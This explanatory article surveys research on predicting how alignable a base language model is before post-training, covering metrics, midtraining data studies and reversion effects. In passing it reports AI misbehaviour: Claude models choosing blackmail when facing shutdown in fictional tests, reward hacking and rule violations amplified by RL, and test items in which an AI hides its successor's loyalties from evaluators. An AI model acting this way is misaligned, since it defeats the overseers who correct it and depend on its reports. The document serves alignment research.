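# Predicting how easily a base model can be aligned before post-training begins

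## Base models, post-training and the meaning of alignability

Developers train a language model in two phases. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, behaves as its developers intend. By the end of pretraining, a developer often has several candidate base models, which may be checkpoints saved at different points in one run or models trained on different mixtures of text. Fully post-training every candidate would show which one makes the best-behaved assistant, but developers usually have the budget for only one or two. They are therefore interested in cheaper measurements of the base models that could forecast the result.

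*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the time and compute used in training. Olmo 3 is a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, with 47 days for pretraining and nine for post-training. Comparing base models by post-training each one would multiply those nine days by the number of candidates. The nine days include a trial-and-error search for settings that suited the particular base model. For one stage, the team ran four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. They later continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of checkpoint a "high-stakes decision" because nearly all of the compute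 that would reveal a checkpoint's quality is used after the choice is made.

### What each stage of training does

In pretraining, the network reads a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document in the same style, including legal briefs and forum arguments. It can also continue a conversation in which one speaker is an AI, and that AI may behave well or badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term alignment prior for how a base model spreads probability over aligned and misaligned behaviour when a prompt casts it as an AI.

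Pretraining and post-training are no longer clearly separate. Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected data, called midtraining. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is instruction data of the kind used in post-training. A "base model" now means a model that has had no post-training, but it may well have been trained on many chats.

Post-training commonly has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example conversations. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million of them, including 150,000 on safety. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer is better than the other. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning (RL),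 the model writes its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

RL can only reward what the model sometimes produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), RL raised the rate at which one version of Qwen3-8B produced the target output from 42.8% to 100%, but the base version started at zero and stayed there. Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), some find that RL extends what a base model can do, while others find that it mostly sharpens existing abilities. The same paper proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, any post-training algorithm can, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model.

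There is also evidence of inertia in fine-tuning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) saved copies of Llama models at successive points of SFT. Training a later copy on an earlier stage's data gave a lower loss than training an earlier copy on a later stage's data, so going back was easier than going forward. These results suggest that post-training does not completely erase a model's earlier state. If it did, measurements on a base model could not predict anything about the model after post-training.

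### Why a chat model's safety test misfires on a base model

A typical safety test gives a chat model a list of harmful requests, and a grader counts how often the model complies. That share is the attack success rate. The test depends on the model treating each prompt as a request. A base model treats it as the opening of a document, and a likely continuation may be another question or something unrelated. *No Second Run* (2026), an account by SII and Xinxu AI of how they pretrained a 30-billion-parameter model, reports that an early version responded to a request for a dinner recommendation by writing a multiple-choice exercise on whether a sentence made sense, then solving it. A similar response to a harmful request would be neither compliance nor refusal.

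*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem the generation gap. Its method, RuDE, avoids the gap by having the base model compare ready-made answers. The gap is wider for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Yu and colleagues report that base models score near zero on end-to-end coding tasks because they cannot reliably write a well-formed tool call.

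Researchers have therefore changed the tests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as unfinished passages for the model to complete. On these, a base model with ordinary pretraining had an attack success rate of 44%, compared with 11% for one whose pretraining data they had reworked for safety. Tice and colleagues asked their models to choose between two actions, and added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining so that the models were familiar with the format. By contrast, *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports results on standard safety benchmarks, such as HarmBench and AdvBench, for models that had no SFT. Developers can run these benchmarks on a base model, but the results are hard to interpret, because a low attack success rate can come from a disposition to refuse or from a failure to answer anything, and post-training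 will soon remove the failure to answer.

### Activations, probes, steering vectors and LoRA

Several of the proposed signals use the model's internals, such as its activations, rather than its answers. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. At each layer, the model has a vector for every token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that researchers can record or alter while the model runs.

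A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors while leaving the model unchanged. For an activation vector *h*, it computes *w·h + b*, with learned weights *w* and offset *b*, and assigns the text to one class (toxic, say) if the result is positive and to the other if it is negative. High accuracy on new texts means that a flat boundary separates the classes, but the model may not rely on that distinction when it writes.

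A steering vector *v* is a direction in the same space. Adding a multiple of it to *h*, giving *h + αv*, pushes the output towards or away from a concept. The coefficient *α* sets how strong the push is, and too strong a push damages the model's general ability.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lets researchers fine-tune a model with fewer resources. It freezes a large weight matrix *W* and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Small fine-tuning trials often use LoRA, as do many studies of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow flawed data.

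### Alignability is relative to a recipe

"Alignability", in the sense used here, comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). In that paper, Li, Chen and colleagues hypothesised that more toxic text in pretraining could make a base model easier to detoxify later. They never define the term formally, but they use it to cover both how far a technique lowers toxic output and how much general capability the model loses in the process. The term needs to be qualified by technique, because in their experiments the same addition of toxic text helped DPO a good deal but SFT only slightly.

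Alignability can be defined as how good an alignment outcome a base model reaches under a stated post-training recipe, and what it takes to reach it. The recipe includes the training data, the algorithms and their order, the settings and the budget. Alignability therefore depends on the recipe as well as the weights, although people often speak of it as a property of the weights alone.

The order of the stages alone can matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares applying RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint with applying SFT and then RL to the same checkpoint, using grade-school mathematics problems. Direct RL raised both the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt and the share that it solved at least once in 32 attempts. RL after SFT mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

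Whether two base models are equally alignable also depends on which training steps count as part of the recipe. The two models of Maini and colleagues were far apart as base models, but both had attack success rates near zero after safety tuning. When the researchers then fine-tuned both on harmless mathematics problems, the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, while the other's barely rose.

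Alignability depends heavily on the post-training recipe, and it would be useless for planning if every change of recipe reordered the candidate base models. A developer just needs their order to hold across recipes close to the one they intend to use, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### The forecast as a ranking problem

Li and colleagues, the RuDE team, state the forecasting task formally. Take a set of base models θ₁, …, θₙ and a post-training task *T*. Write PostTrain(θ, *T*) for the model that results from post-training θ on *T*, and S_gen for its score afterwards. The aim is a score *S* that one can compute on the base model alone and for which, for any two models *i* and *j*,

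S(θᵢ, T) > S(θⱼ, T) ⟹ S_gen(PostTrain(θᵢ, T)) > S_gen(PostTrain(θⱼ, T)).

The condition is that whichever model scores higher before post-training should also score higher after it. This becomes a statement about alignability if S_gen is an alignment outcome and PostTrain uses the same recipe for every model. The condition concerns only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences.

It is also very strict, because with ten models the score must order all 45 pairs correctly. Researchers therefore usually report a correlation instead, often Spearman's, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. But a developer who can post-train only one candidate cares mostly about the top of the ranking, which can be wrong even when the correlation is fairly high. *No Second Run* compared average scores on capability benchmarks,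 not alignment, before and after a small SFT run. Across 13 checkpoints the correlation was 0.80, but the checkpoint with the best base score came third after SFT, and the one that came first had started sixth. Across ten later checkpoints the correlation was 0.44, and the checkpoint with the best base score finished sixth. The checkpoint chosen by base score would have finished 0.6 points below the best one in the first group and 1.1 points below in the second. *No Second Run* did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so some of these changes in rank may be noise.

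### Ranking concepts, checkpoints and models

Much of the evidence that might support using a signal comes from a different kind of comparison from the one a developer faces. Three questions are easy to confuse: which concept is easiest to control in one model, which checkpoint from one training run is easiest to align, and which of several differently trained models is easiest to align.

Suppose a researcher finds that, within one model, steering works best on the concepts that probes separate most cleanly. This helps in deciding which concepts to steer but not in choosing a model, because the formula needs more than one θ to compare. The pattern also may not hold across models. Concepts within a model may differ because some topics are more common in the training text, but models differ in other ways as well. For example, a model with larger activations may need a larger *α* for every concept,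 which a ranking of concepts within that model would not show.

In capability research, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) forecasts which problems a new post-training run will improve, given the base model. The best signal from the base model correlated with the gains at 0.36 for one base model and 0.17 for another. The gains of a single existing post-trained checkpoint were better predictors, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. Such correlations can help a developer choose training problems, but not choose between the base models. Similarly, ranking checkpoints or models counts as forecasting alignability, but ranking concepts does not.

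Checkpoints of one run share an architecture and differ mainly in how much training they have had, which makes the comparison clean but also makes base scores look more predictive than they are. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that checkpoints with a higher success rate before RL generally had a higher one after it. But most abilities improve over a run, and two quantities that both rise with training will correlate even if neither carries any further information about the other. A late plateau in the base score is a harder test. In *No Second Run*, the average base score stayed around 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens while the score after SFT rose from 65.3 to 66.8, so someone relying on the base score might have stopped the run before that gain.

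Differently trained models can vary in data, size and architecture all at once. Yu and colleagues compared ten public base models' scores on existing coding benchmarks with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software. The correlations ranged from 0.83 for one benchmark to −0.39 for the widely used HumanEval. These models came from several developers, each with its own post-training, so the correlations reflect differences in post-training as well as in the base models. *OctoThinker* (2025) applied the same RL training to two base models. Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning grew steadily longer and stayed coherent, while Llama-3.2-3B repeated itself up to the length limit and improved little. The paper attributes the contrast to pretraining, though neither model's pretraining is public.

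The cleanest design keeps post-training the same and varies only one thing in pretraining, but it takes a lot of compute. Tice and colleagues spent about 20,000 H100-hours on each of four models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI, then gave all four the same SFT and DPO. Before post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action in 51% of test scenarios, against 45% for the model trained on ordinary data. After post-training, that order reversed. The model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs had the lowest rate both before and after. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, its final rate was 9%, against 34% for the ordinary model. Testing the base models would therefore have correctly identified the best of the four, but would have misjudged which of the two worst would improve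 more in post-training.

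## Choosing the outcome to be predicted

Li and colleagues' ranking condition leaves one term unspecified, S_gen, the score after post-training. Until that score is specified, the claim that one base model is easier to align than another is neither true nor false. Researchers have used at least four different measures, and the same models can rank differently on each.

### Four outcomes and how to measure them

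Write θ_R for the model that results from applying recipe *R* to base model θ. The simplest outcome is its misbehaviour rate:

M(θ_R) = (test prompts on which θ_R misbehaves) ÷ (all test prompts).

One possible outcome is the attack success rate after every candidate base model gets the same post-training data and compute. This makes the comparison fair, but a thorough recipe can push every model's rate close to zero. Safety tuning did this to both of Maini and colleagues' models, which left no ranking to predict.

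Training cost is the amount of data or compute that a model needs to reach a set rate τ:

n_τ(θ) = the smallest *n* for which M(θ_R,n) ≤ τ,

where θ_R,n is the model after *n* training examples. Measuring it takes several fine-tuning runs of different sizes. In its work on midtraining models on documents about their intended behaviour, Anthropic varied the later alignment data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, and the midtrained model was less misaligned at every size.

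Capability loss is harder to define than it looks. Subtracting the final model's benchmark score from the base model's would understate the loss, because post-training also teaches a model to answer in the expected format, which raises scores by itself. A better comparison uses a second recipe *R₀*, the same as *R* except that ordinary instruction data replaces the alignment data:

L(θ) = C(θ_R₀) − C(θ_R),

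where C is the average benchmark score. Refusals of harmless requests need counting as well, since a model that refuses everything has an excellent misbehaviour rate.

Durability concerns what happens afterwards. For some later stress *P*, the rise in misbehaviour is

D_P(θ) = M(P(θ_R)) − M(θ_R),

and a small rise means a durable result. The stress can be a set of adversarial prompts, which leaves the weights alone, or further fine-tuning, or a long run of RL on a capability such as coding. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report alignment gains that persisted under adversarial pressure. A model could pass that test and still lose its alignment in a fine-tune, so the forecast has to name the stress. It should also give the rate after the stress, because a model that always misbehaves has a perfect D_P of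 zero.

### Two checkpoints that swap places

Suppose that a developer puts two checkpoints, A and B, through the same 20,000 alignment examples and gets these (invented) results:

| Outcome | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate after 20,000 examples | 3% | 5% | A |
| Examples needed to reach a rate of 10% | 8,000 | 2,000 | B |
| Benchmark points lost | 1 | 4 | A |
| Misbehaviour rate after later fine-tuning on mathematics | 24% | 9% | B |

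B learns quickly and then levels off. A learns slowly and ends with a lower misbehaviour rate, but that rate rises by 21 points after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with four points for B. A signal that favours A would correctly predict the misbehaviour rate and the capability loss, but would be wrong about learning speed and resistance to later fine-tuning.

Small choices in how an outcome is defined and measured also matter. If the developer sets the threshold at 4% instead of 10%, A needs less training, because B never reaches 4%. With 200 test prompts, the gap between 3% and 5% is four prompts, or about one standard error, so a signal's failure to predict it would matter little.

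The best outcome to predict depends on what will happen to the model. A developer who plans to release the weights has good reason to prioritize the durability of alignment under fine-tuning, since anyone will be able to fine-tune the model.

### When safety data enters pretraining

The rankings of real base models change in much the same way. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens each. They used the architecture of SmolLM2, a small open model, and trained on a mixture of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Their safety data came from Maini and colleagues and included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals.

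The four versions differed only in when the safety data was introduced. One had it from the start, another after 20% of the tokens and a third after 60%. Until then, the second and third were trained only on text that a grader had rated safe, and the fourth was trained only on such text throughout.

In one set of runs, the researchers also scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. A model that has learned to predict this marker can generate text with SafeBeam, a search that keeps ten candidate continuations at a time and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the marker and draws each token from the ten most probable.

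Sam and colleagues tested each version as a base model, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after one further pass of fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. They also searched for adversarial suffixes, strings that make a model begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". The best starting point for the safety data was different in different columns and rows:

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
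|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, base model | 20% or 60% | From the outset |
| Harmful requests, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | From the outset |
| Harmful requests, after mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | From the outset |
| Adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The mathematics row is uncertain because Sam and colleagues report the best start for ordinary sampling as roughly 20% in one place and "0% or 20%" in another. The two starts probably performed similarly. Among the four base models, the one with safe-only data was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which fits earlier findings that a model with no exposure to harmful material is more prone to go along with it.

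A developer choosing among these four models would therefore first have to decide how to generate text from the finished model. With SafeBeam, they should prefer the model trained on safety data from the start, unless adversarial suffixes are the main worry, in which case a later start did better. With ordinary sampling, they should prefer the model whose safety data started at 20%, or perhaps 60%.

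Whether a signal picks the best base model also depends on the outcome. Linear probes on the final layer separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly when safety data was included from the start, especially with the marker. Choosing the base model with the highest probe separability would have selected the best one for SafeBeam on plain harmful requests, but not the best one for ordinary sampling.

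Capability varied little, with average benchmark scores of 37.2% when starting at the outset, 36.7% when starting at 20%, 35.6% when starting at 60%, and 36.1% with safe-only data. Under ordinary sampling, the models with early starts complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of these requests, but the answers they gave were more often helpful.

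The study confounds the timing of safety data with its quantity. A model that switches to the mixture with safety data 20% of the way through pretraining trains on 480 billion tokens of that mixture, while one that switches at 60% trains on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the number of safety tokens. This rules out the explanation that more safety data is always better, but a middling amount could still be best regardless of when it is introduced. The error bands also appear to come from repeated sampling rather than repeated pretraining, and all four models are the same small size. The study is good evidence that the models' ranking can depend on the outcome chosen, but weaker evidence for any particular schedule.

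### Reversion towards pretraining behaviour

Training on a few thousand mathematics problems can disturb a model's earlier safety training. In 2024, *Language Models Resist Alignment* proposed that this happens because fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency it called elasticity. The paper distinguishes resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, from rebound, a more heavily aligned model's tendency to return to that distribution faster.

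The theory treats a model as a compressor of everything it has trained on. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. As D₃ grows,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|.

The symbol Θ means "of the order of". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times the size of the alignment data, then new fine-tuning changes the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data. It also assumes that the model compresses the pretraining, alignment and new fine-tuning data jointly, whereas developers train on them one after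 another.

The experiments gave mixed support for resistance. Going back was easier than going forward in every comparison, but the gap in loss ranged from only 0.0002 to 0.096 across three models and three datasets.

To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer before the unsafe training but less safe after it. Ranking the models by their misbehaviour rate before the unsafe training therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by durability.

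They also ran the test on three TinyLlama checkpoints, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoints lost their alignment faster at first. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models also lost it faster at first. If this holds for current models, a later checkpoint may be better in most respects but worse at keeping the behavior it learns in post-training. However, the models were small by today's standards, and the researchers did not track elasticity through a whole cycle of pretraining and alignment.

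*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples cause far more reversion than others. Examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the training target, cause the most. Durability under further fine-tuning therefore depends on what the data contains, even when the amount is the same.

A model may also revert to its pretrained behaviour without any new training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced shutdown. They hypothesise that where safety training has gaps, a model reverts to what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI in such a story. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They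 cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character.

Data volume cannot be the whole explanation, however, because a small dataset sometimes has more effect than a much larger earlier one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning ships' crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

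When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. The altered model endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it in conversation, so a chat-based test would have missed the change. The experiment is artificial and most of its conditions had a single random seed, but noise is unlikely to explain a drop of 77 points.

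### Whether early alignment survives long reinforcement learning

Long RL on capabilities is the stress that matters most for the strongest models and is hardest for outside researchers to reproduce. Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, has built its agenda around this stress. It argues that long-horizon RL may be the most critical source of misalignment, and that the resulting misalignment may be difficult to remove. It therefore wants to give models a starting point from which good behaviour persists through the rest of training.

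Geodesic is looking for midtraining and early fine-tuning data that would stop a model from exploring misaligned patterns of reasoning, make it resist learning them if training rewards them, keep them from spreading to new situations, and prevent emergent misalignment. It says the field has not seriously tested how much a good starting point can help with this.

Its plan is to prepare large open models, mostly the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, in different ways and then train them with RL on agentic tasks. In a related project, Young and others at Geodesic are comparing how well different methods prevent early forms of "training gaming", which the researchers expect RL to select for.

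Geodesic has moved from pretraining to midtraining, partly because starting late seems to make little difference. Tice and colleagues measured 13.2% misalignment after post-training when documents about well-behaved AIs were included throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they were included only in the final 1%.

A small mathematical model shows why the starting point might matter. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a policy picks action *i* with probability πᵢ, and training raises that action's score at the rate πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ the current average. For two actions that share the highest reward *r*,

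d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (r − r̄)(π₁ − π₂).

The right-hand side is positive whenever action 1 is ahead, so action 1's lead keeps growing. If an honest and a dishonest way of reasoning earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start comes to dominate.

The result is different when cheating earns more reward. Geodesic gave the model an honest method that solved 80% of tasks and a cheat that always earned the reward. With a favourable start, the model learned the honest method first, but it switched to the cheat after enough further training. Geodesic stresses that none of this proves that language models behave the same way.

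*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives one demonstration, in a real but artificially constructed language model, of RL selecting a behaviour that was already present. The model contained two personas, Alice and Bob, each of which succeeded on a different set of tasks. RL on Bob's tasks raised accuracy on those tasks and reduced it to 0% on Alice's, although the underlying questions were identical.

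The closest thing to a full-scale test is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. OpenAI took a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini and made three versions: one midtrained on roughly 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, one on a similar amount about misbehaving AIs, and one with no such midtraining. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included RL on mathematics and coding but no safety training.

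On multiple-choice questions close to the midtraining documents, the three versions stayed in the expected order. On most chat tests, the two midtrained versions scored about the same, and at least as high as the version without midtraining. The three versions' average scores on agentic tests did not differ significantly. A forecast based on the multiple-choice answers would therefore have been right about later multiple-choice answers, but there was almost no difference in agentic work to predict. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, so RL did not simply reduce alignment.

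Kutasov and colleagues are more optimistic. In their experiments with a Claude Haiku-sized model, the gains from constitution documents lasted through RL and combined well with it. But they chose RL environments that target harmlessness, so the reward encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

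The type of post-training may matter as much as its length. Baines and colleagues repeated their crew experiment on a Gemma model with RL instead of supervised fine-tuning. Midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning and by only 8 after RL without visible reasoning.

Most results on emergent misalignment are discouraging. Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic reports that alignment pretraining did not reduce it in models fine-tuned on risky advice. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task) as compatible with good behaviour did not protect Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) had more success with a narrower aim. Its documents taught Nemotron 3 Super that AIs behave unsafely only in a "quarantine" mode, and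 later fine-tuning on risky advice in that mode caused less misbehaviour outside it.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) counts rule violations before and after RL on tasks with automatic checks. In one set of tests, violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to 48 in 48. In nine cases where the starting model had committed none in 36 attempts, the trained model committed 32. Finding no violations in 36 attempts is compatible with a true rate of several per cent, which is enough for RL to amplify if breaking the rule earns more reward. A developer who expects long RL on such tasks therefore cannot use a low violation rate beforehand to forecast the rate afterwards.

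## Testing the base model's answers before any training

Asking a base model questions is the prediction method that takes the least compute. SFT and DPO change a model less than long RL does, so a base model's answers might still predict how it will rank against other models after SFT or DPO. Researchers have tried two kinds of question. In the first, the model plays the role of an AI, and researchers count how often it picks a misaligned action. In the second, they show the model a good answer and a flawed answer to the same request and count how often it picks the good one.

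### Prompts that a base model can handle

A base model continues documents, so the test must be a document whose natural continuation is an answer. It can be an unfinished passage, as in Maini and colleagues' tests, or a series of solved examples followed by an unsolved one. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that stop just before the letter. In each prompt, they told the model that it is an AI, described a situation, listed two actions labelled A and B, and ended with "Answer:" and an open bracket. The most natural next token is A or B, so the researchers get a choice even though the model cannot hold a conversation.

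In one question, the AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would usually help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 of these questions, 2,671 from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook.

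Small models often lean towards one position in the list. The researchers therefore asked every question in four layouts and in both orders, which makes more than 33,000 prompts per model. Using both orders stops a lean towards A from counting for or against alignment, but the lean still affects the result. If position decides a share *s* of the answers, and the model picks the misaligned option at a rate *m* on the rest, the measured rate is

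0.5*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

A model that ignored the content would score 50%, so a rate near 50% can mean either that the model is inclined to misbehave half the time or that it did not follow the questions.

The rate estimates one part of the model's alignment prior. The prior depends on the persona in the prompt, so the same weights have a different prior for "an AI" than for other characters. Tice and colleagues tried to build a prior for a character named only by a special token, using about 29,000 stories in which the character behaves well. When prompted to act as that character, the model chose the misaligned action less often than an ordinary model did. The researchers had also removed other AI content from its training text, which may explain part of the difference.

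### Four data mixtures and one recipe

The main experiment compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model trained on unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers removed every document that a keyword list flagged as being about AI or about menacing non-human minds, roughly 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to replace them. The remaining two trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents show AIs facing the test's dilemmas and behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

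The team generated nearly 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question, but none for the textbook questions, which test whether the effect carries over to new situations. All four models then went through the same post-training, with two passes over the SFT conversations followed by DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers.

The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The two right-hand columns use the article questions. In the last column, each question follows a system prompt (a standing instruction) that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

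| Training text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Differences between the base models persisted after post-training. With the system prompt, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs was still about two-thirds as wide as before. Another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code left the models' rates close to their post-training levels.

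The choice of recipe helps explain why the gap lasted. Its safety examples mostly concern harmful requests and toxic language, while the test concerns deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the rise from 9% to 13% in their best model. A recipe aimed at the tested behaviour might have brought all four models close to zero, as safety tuning did with Maini and colleagues' two models. The base models also differed in traits such as Machiavellianism on a personality questionnaire, but the same post-training removed most of those differences.

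A system prompt that stated only that the model was an AI assistant raised the unfiltered model's rate from 35% to 41% but barely changed the filtered model's. This is consistent with the unfiltered model having learned negative associations with AIs from the web. Adding "helpful, honest, and harmless" to the prompt lowered the unfiltered model's rate to 34%.

The extra documents lowered capability somewhat. Across seven benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the filtered one 48% and the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs 45%. Most of that drop came from two tests, one of easy science questions (85% to 74%) and one of physical common sense (66% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%). The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs averaged 46%, so the drop probably comes from adding synthetic text of any kind. When the team added the documents about well-behaved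 AIs only in midtraining or later, the average was 47%.

Each mixture had only one training run. The error bars, mostly one or two points, come from rewording and reordering the prompts, so they do not show how much a second run with a different random seed would differ. Chance is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between the unfiltered base model and the one trained on well-behaved AIs, but it could explain the six-point gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained on misbehaving AIs.

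### Where the base rates gave the wrong order

During post-training, the model trained on misbehaving AIs overtook both the unfiltered model and the filtered one. The base models' rates put four of the six pairs in the right order, and the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after post-training is only 0.4. On the textbook questions, the unfiltered model and the one trained on misbehaving AIs both scored 40% before post-training. Afterward, with the system prompt, they scored 31% and 15%, respectively.

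Position bias probably does not explain the reversal. The unfiltered model's answers depended on position more than the other models' did, which would pull its rate towards 50%. But even if a fifth of its answers had depended only on position, its rate on the rest would have been about 29% with the system prompt, compared with 21% for the model trained on misbehaving AIs.

Tice and colleagues suggest that including text about bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which is also the hypothesis of *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Their other runs support this only in part. They trained two more models on misaligned documents late, one in midtraining alone and the other in a final billion tokens after it. These models had misalignment rates of 67% and 74% before post-training and were still the worst of all after it, at 42% and 43% with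 the system prompt. Both were trained on about a tenth as much misaligned text as the earlier model, so either the timing or the amount could account for the difference.

The researchers cannot explain why the model that read misaligned documents throughout pretraining became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though it was still reading the same proportion of them.

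OpenAI reported a similar reversal in its larger replication. On a benchmark of concern for people's long-term welfare, the version midtrained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the version midtrained on documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents about misbehaving AIs make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it needs less RL to learn to avoid them. Although the replication used the same collection of documents, it makes a fluke in one training run a less likely explanation for the reversal.

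Base rates seem to predict final rates better when the comparison includes all eleven models that Tice and colleagues trained, some of which combined filtering with documents about well-behaved AIs. The Spearman correlation between base and final rates on the article questions, computed from the published figures, is about 0.8 with or without the system prompt. This mostly reflects large differences between kinds of training mixture. Among the six models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, the correlation is about −0.1 with the system prompt and zero without it. The model with the lowest base rate (0.9%) ranked third of the six after post-training, and the model with the highest (9.2%) ranked second. The base rate would therefore not help a developer who has already decided to use such documents choose among models like these.

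Comparing models of different ability is even harder, because the rate of misaligned answers depends on a model's understanding as well as its disposition. OLMo-3 7B, a public model whose post-training data the study used, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time without a system prompt, less than half as often as the unfiltered model. But it also averaged 66% on the capability benchmarks, compared with the unfiltered model's 49%. Comparing checkpoints from one run can raise the same problem. The study's models were first trained on multiple-choice questions in midtraining, so a checkpoint saved before that stage would be less familiar with the test's format than a later one.

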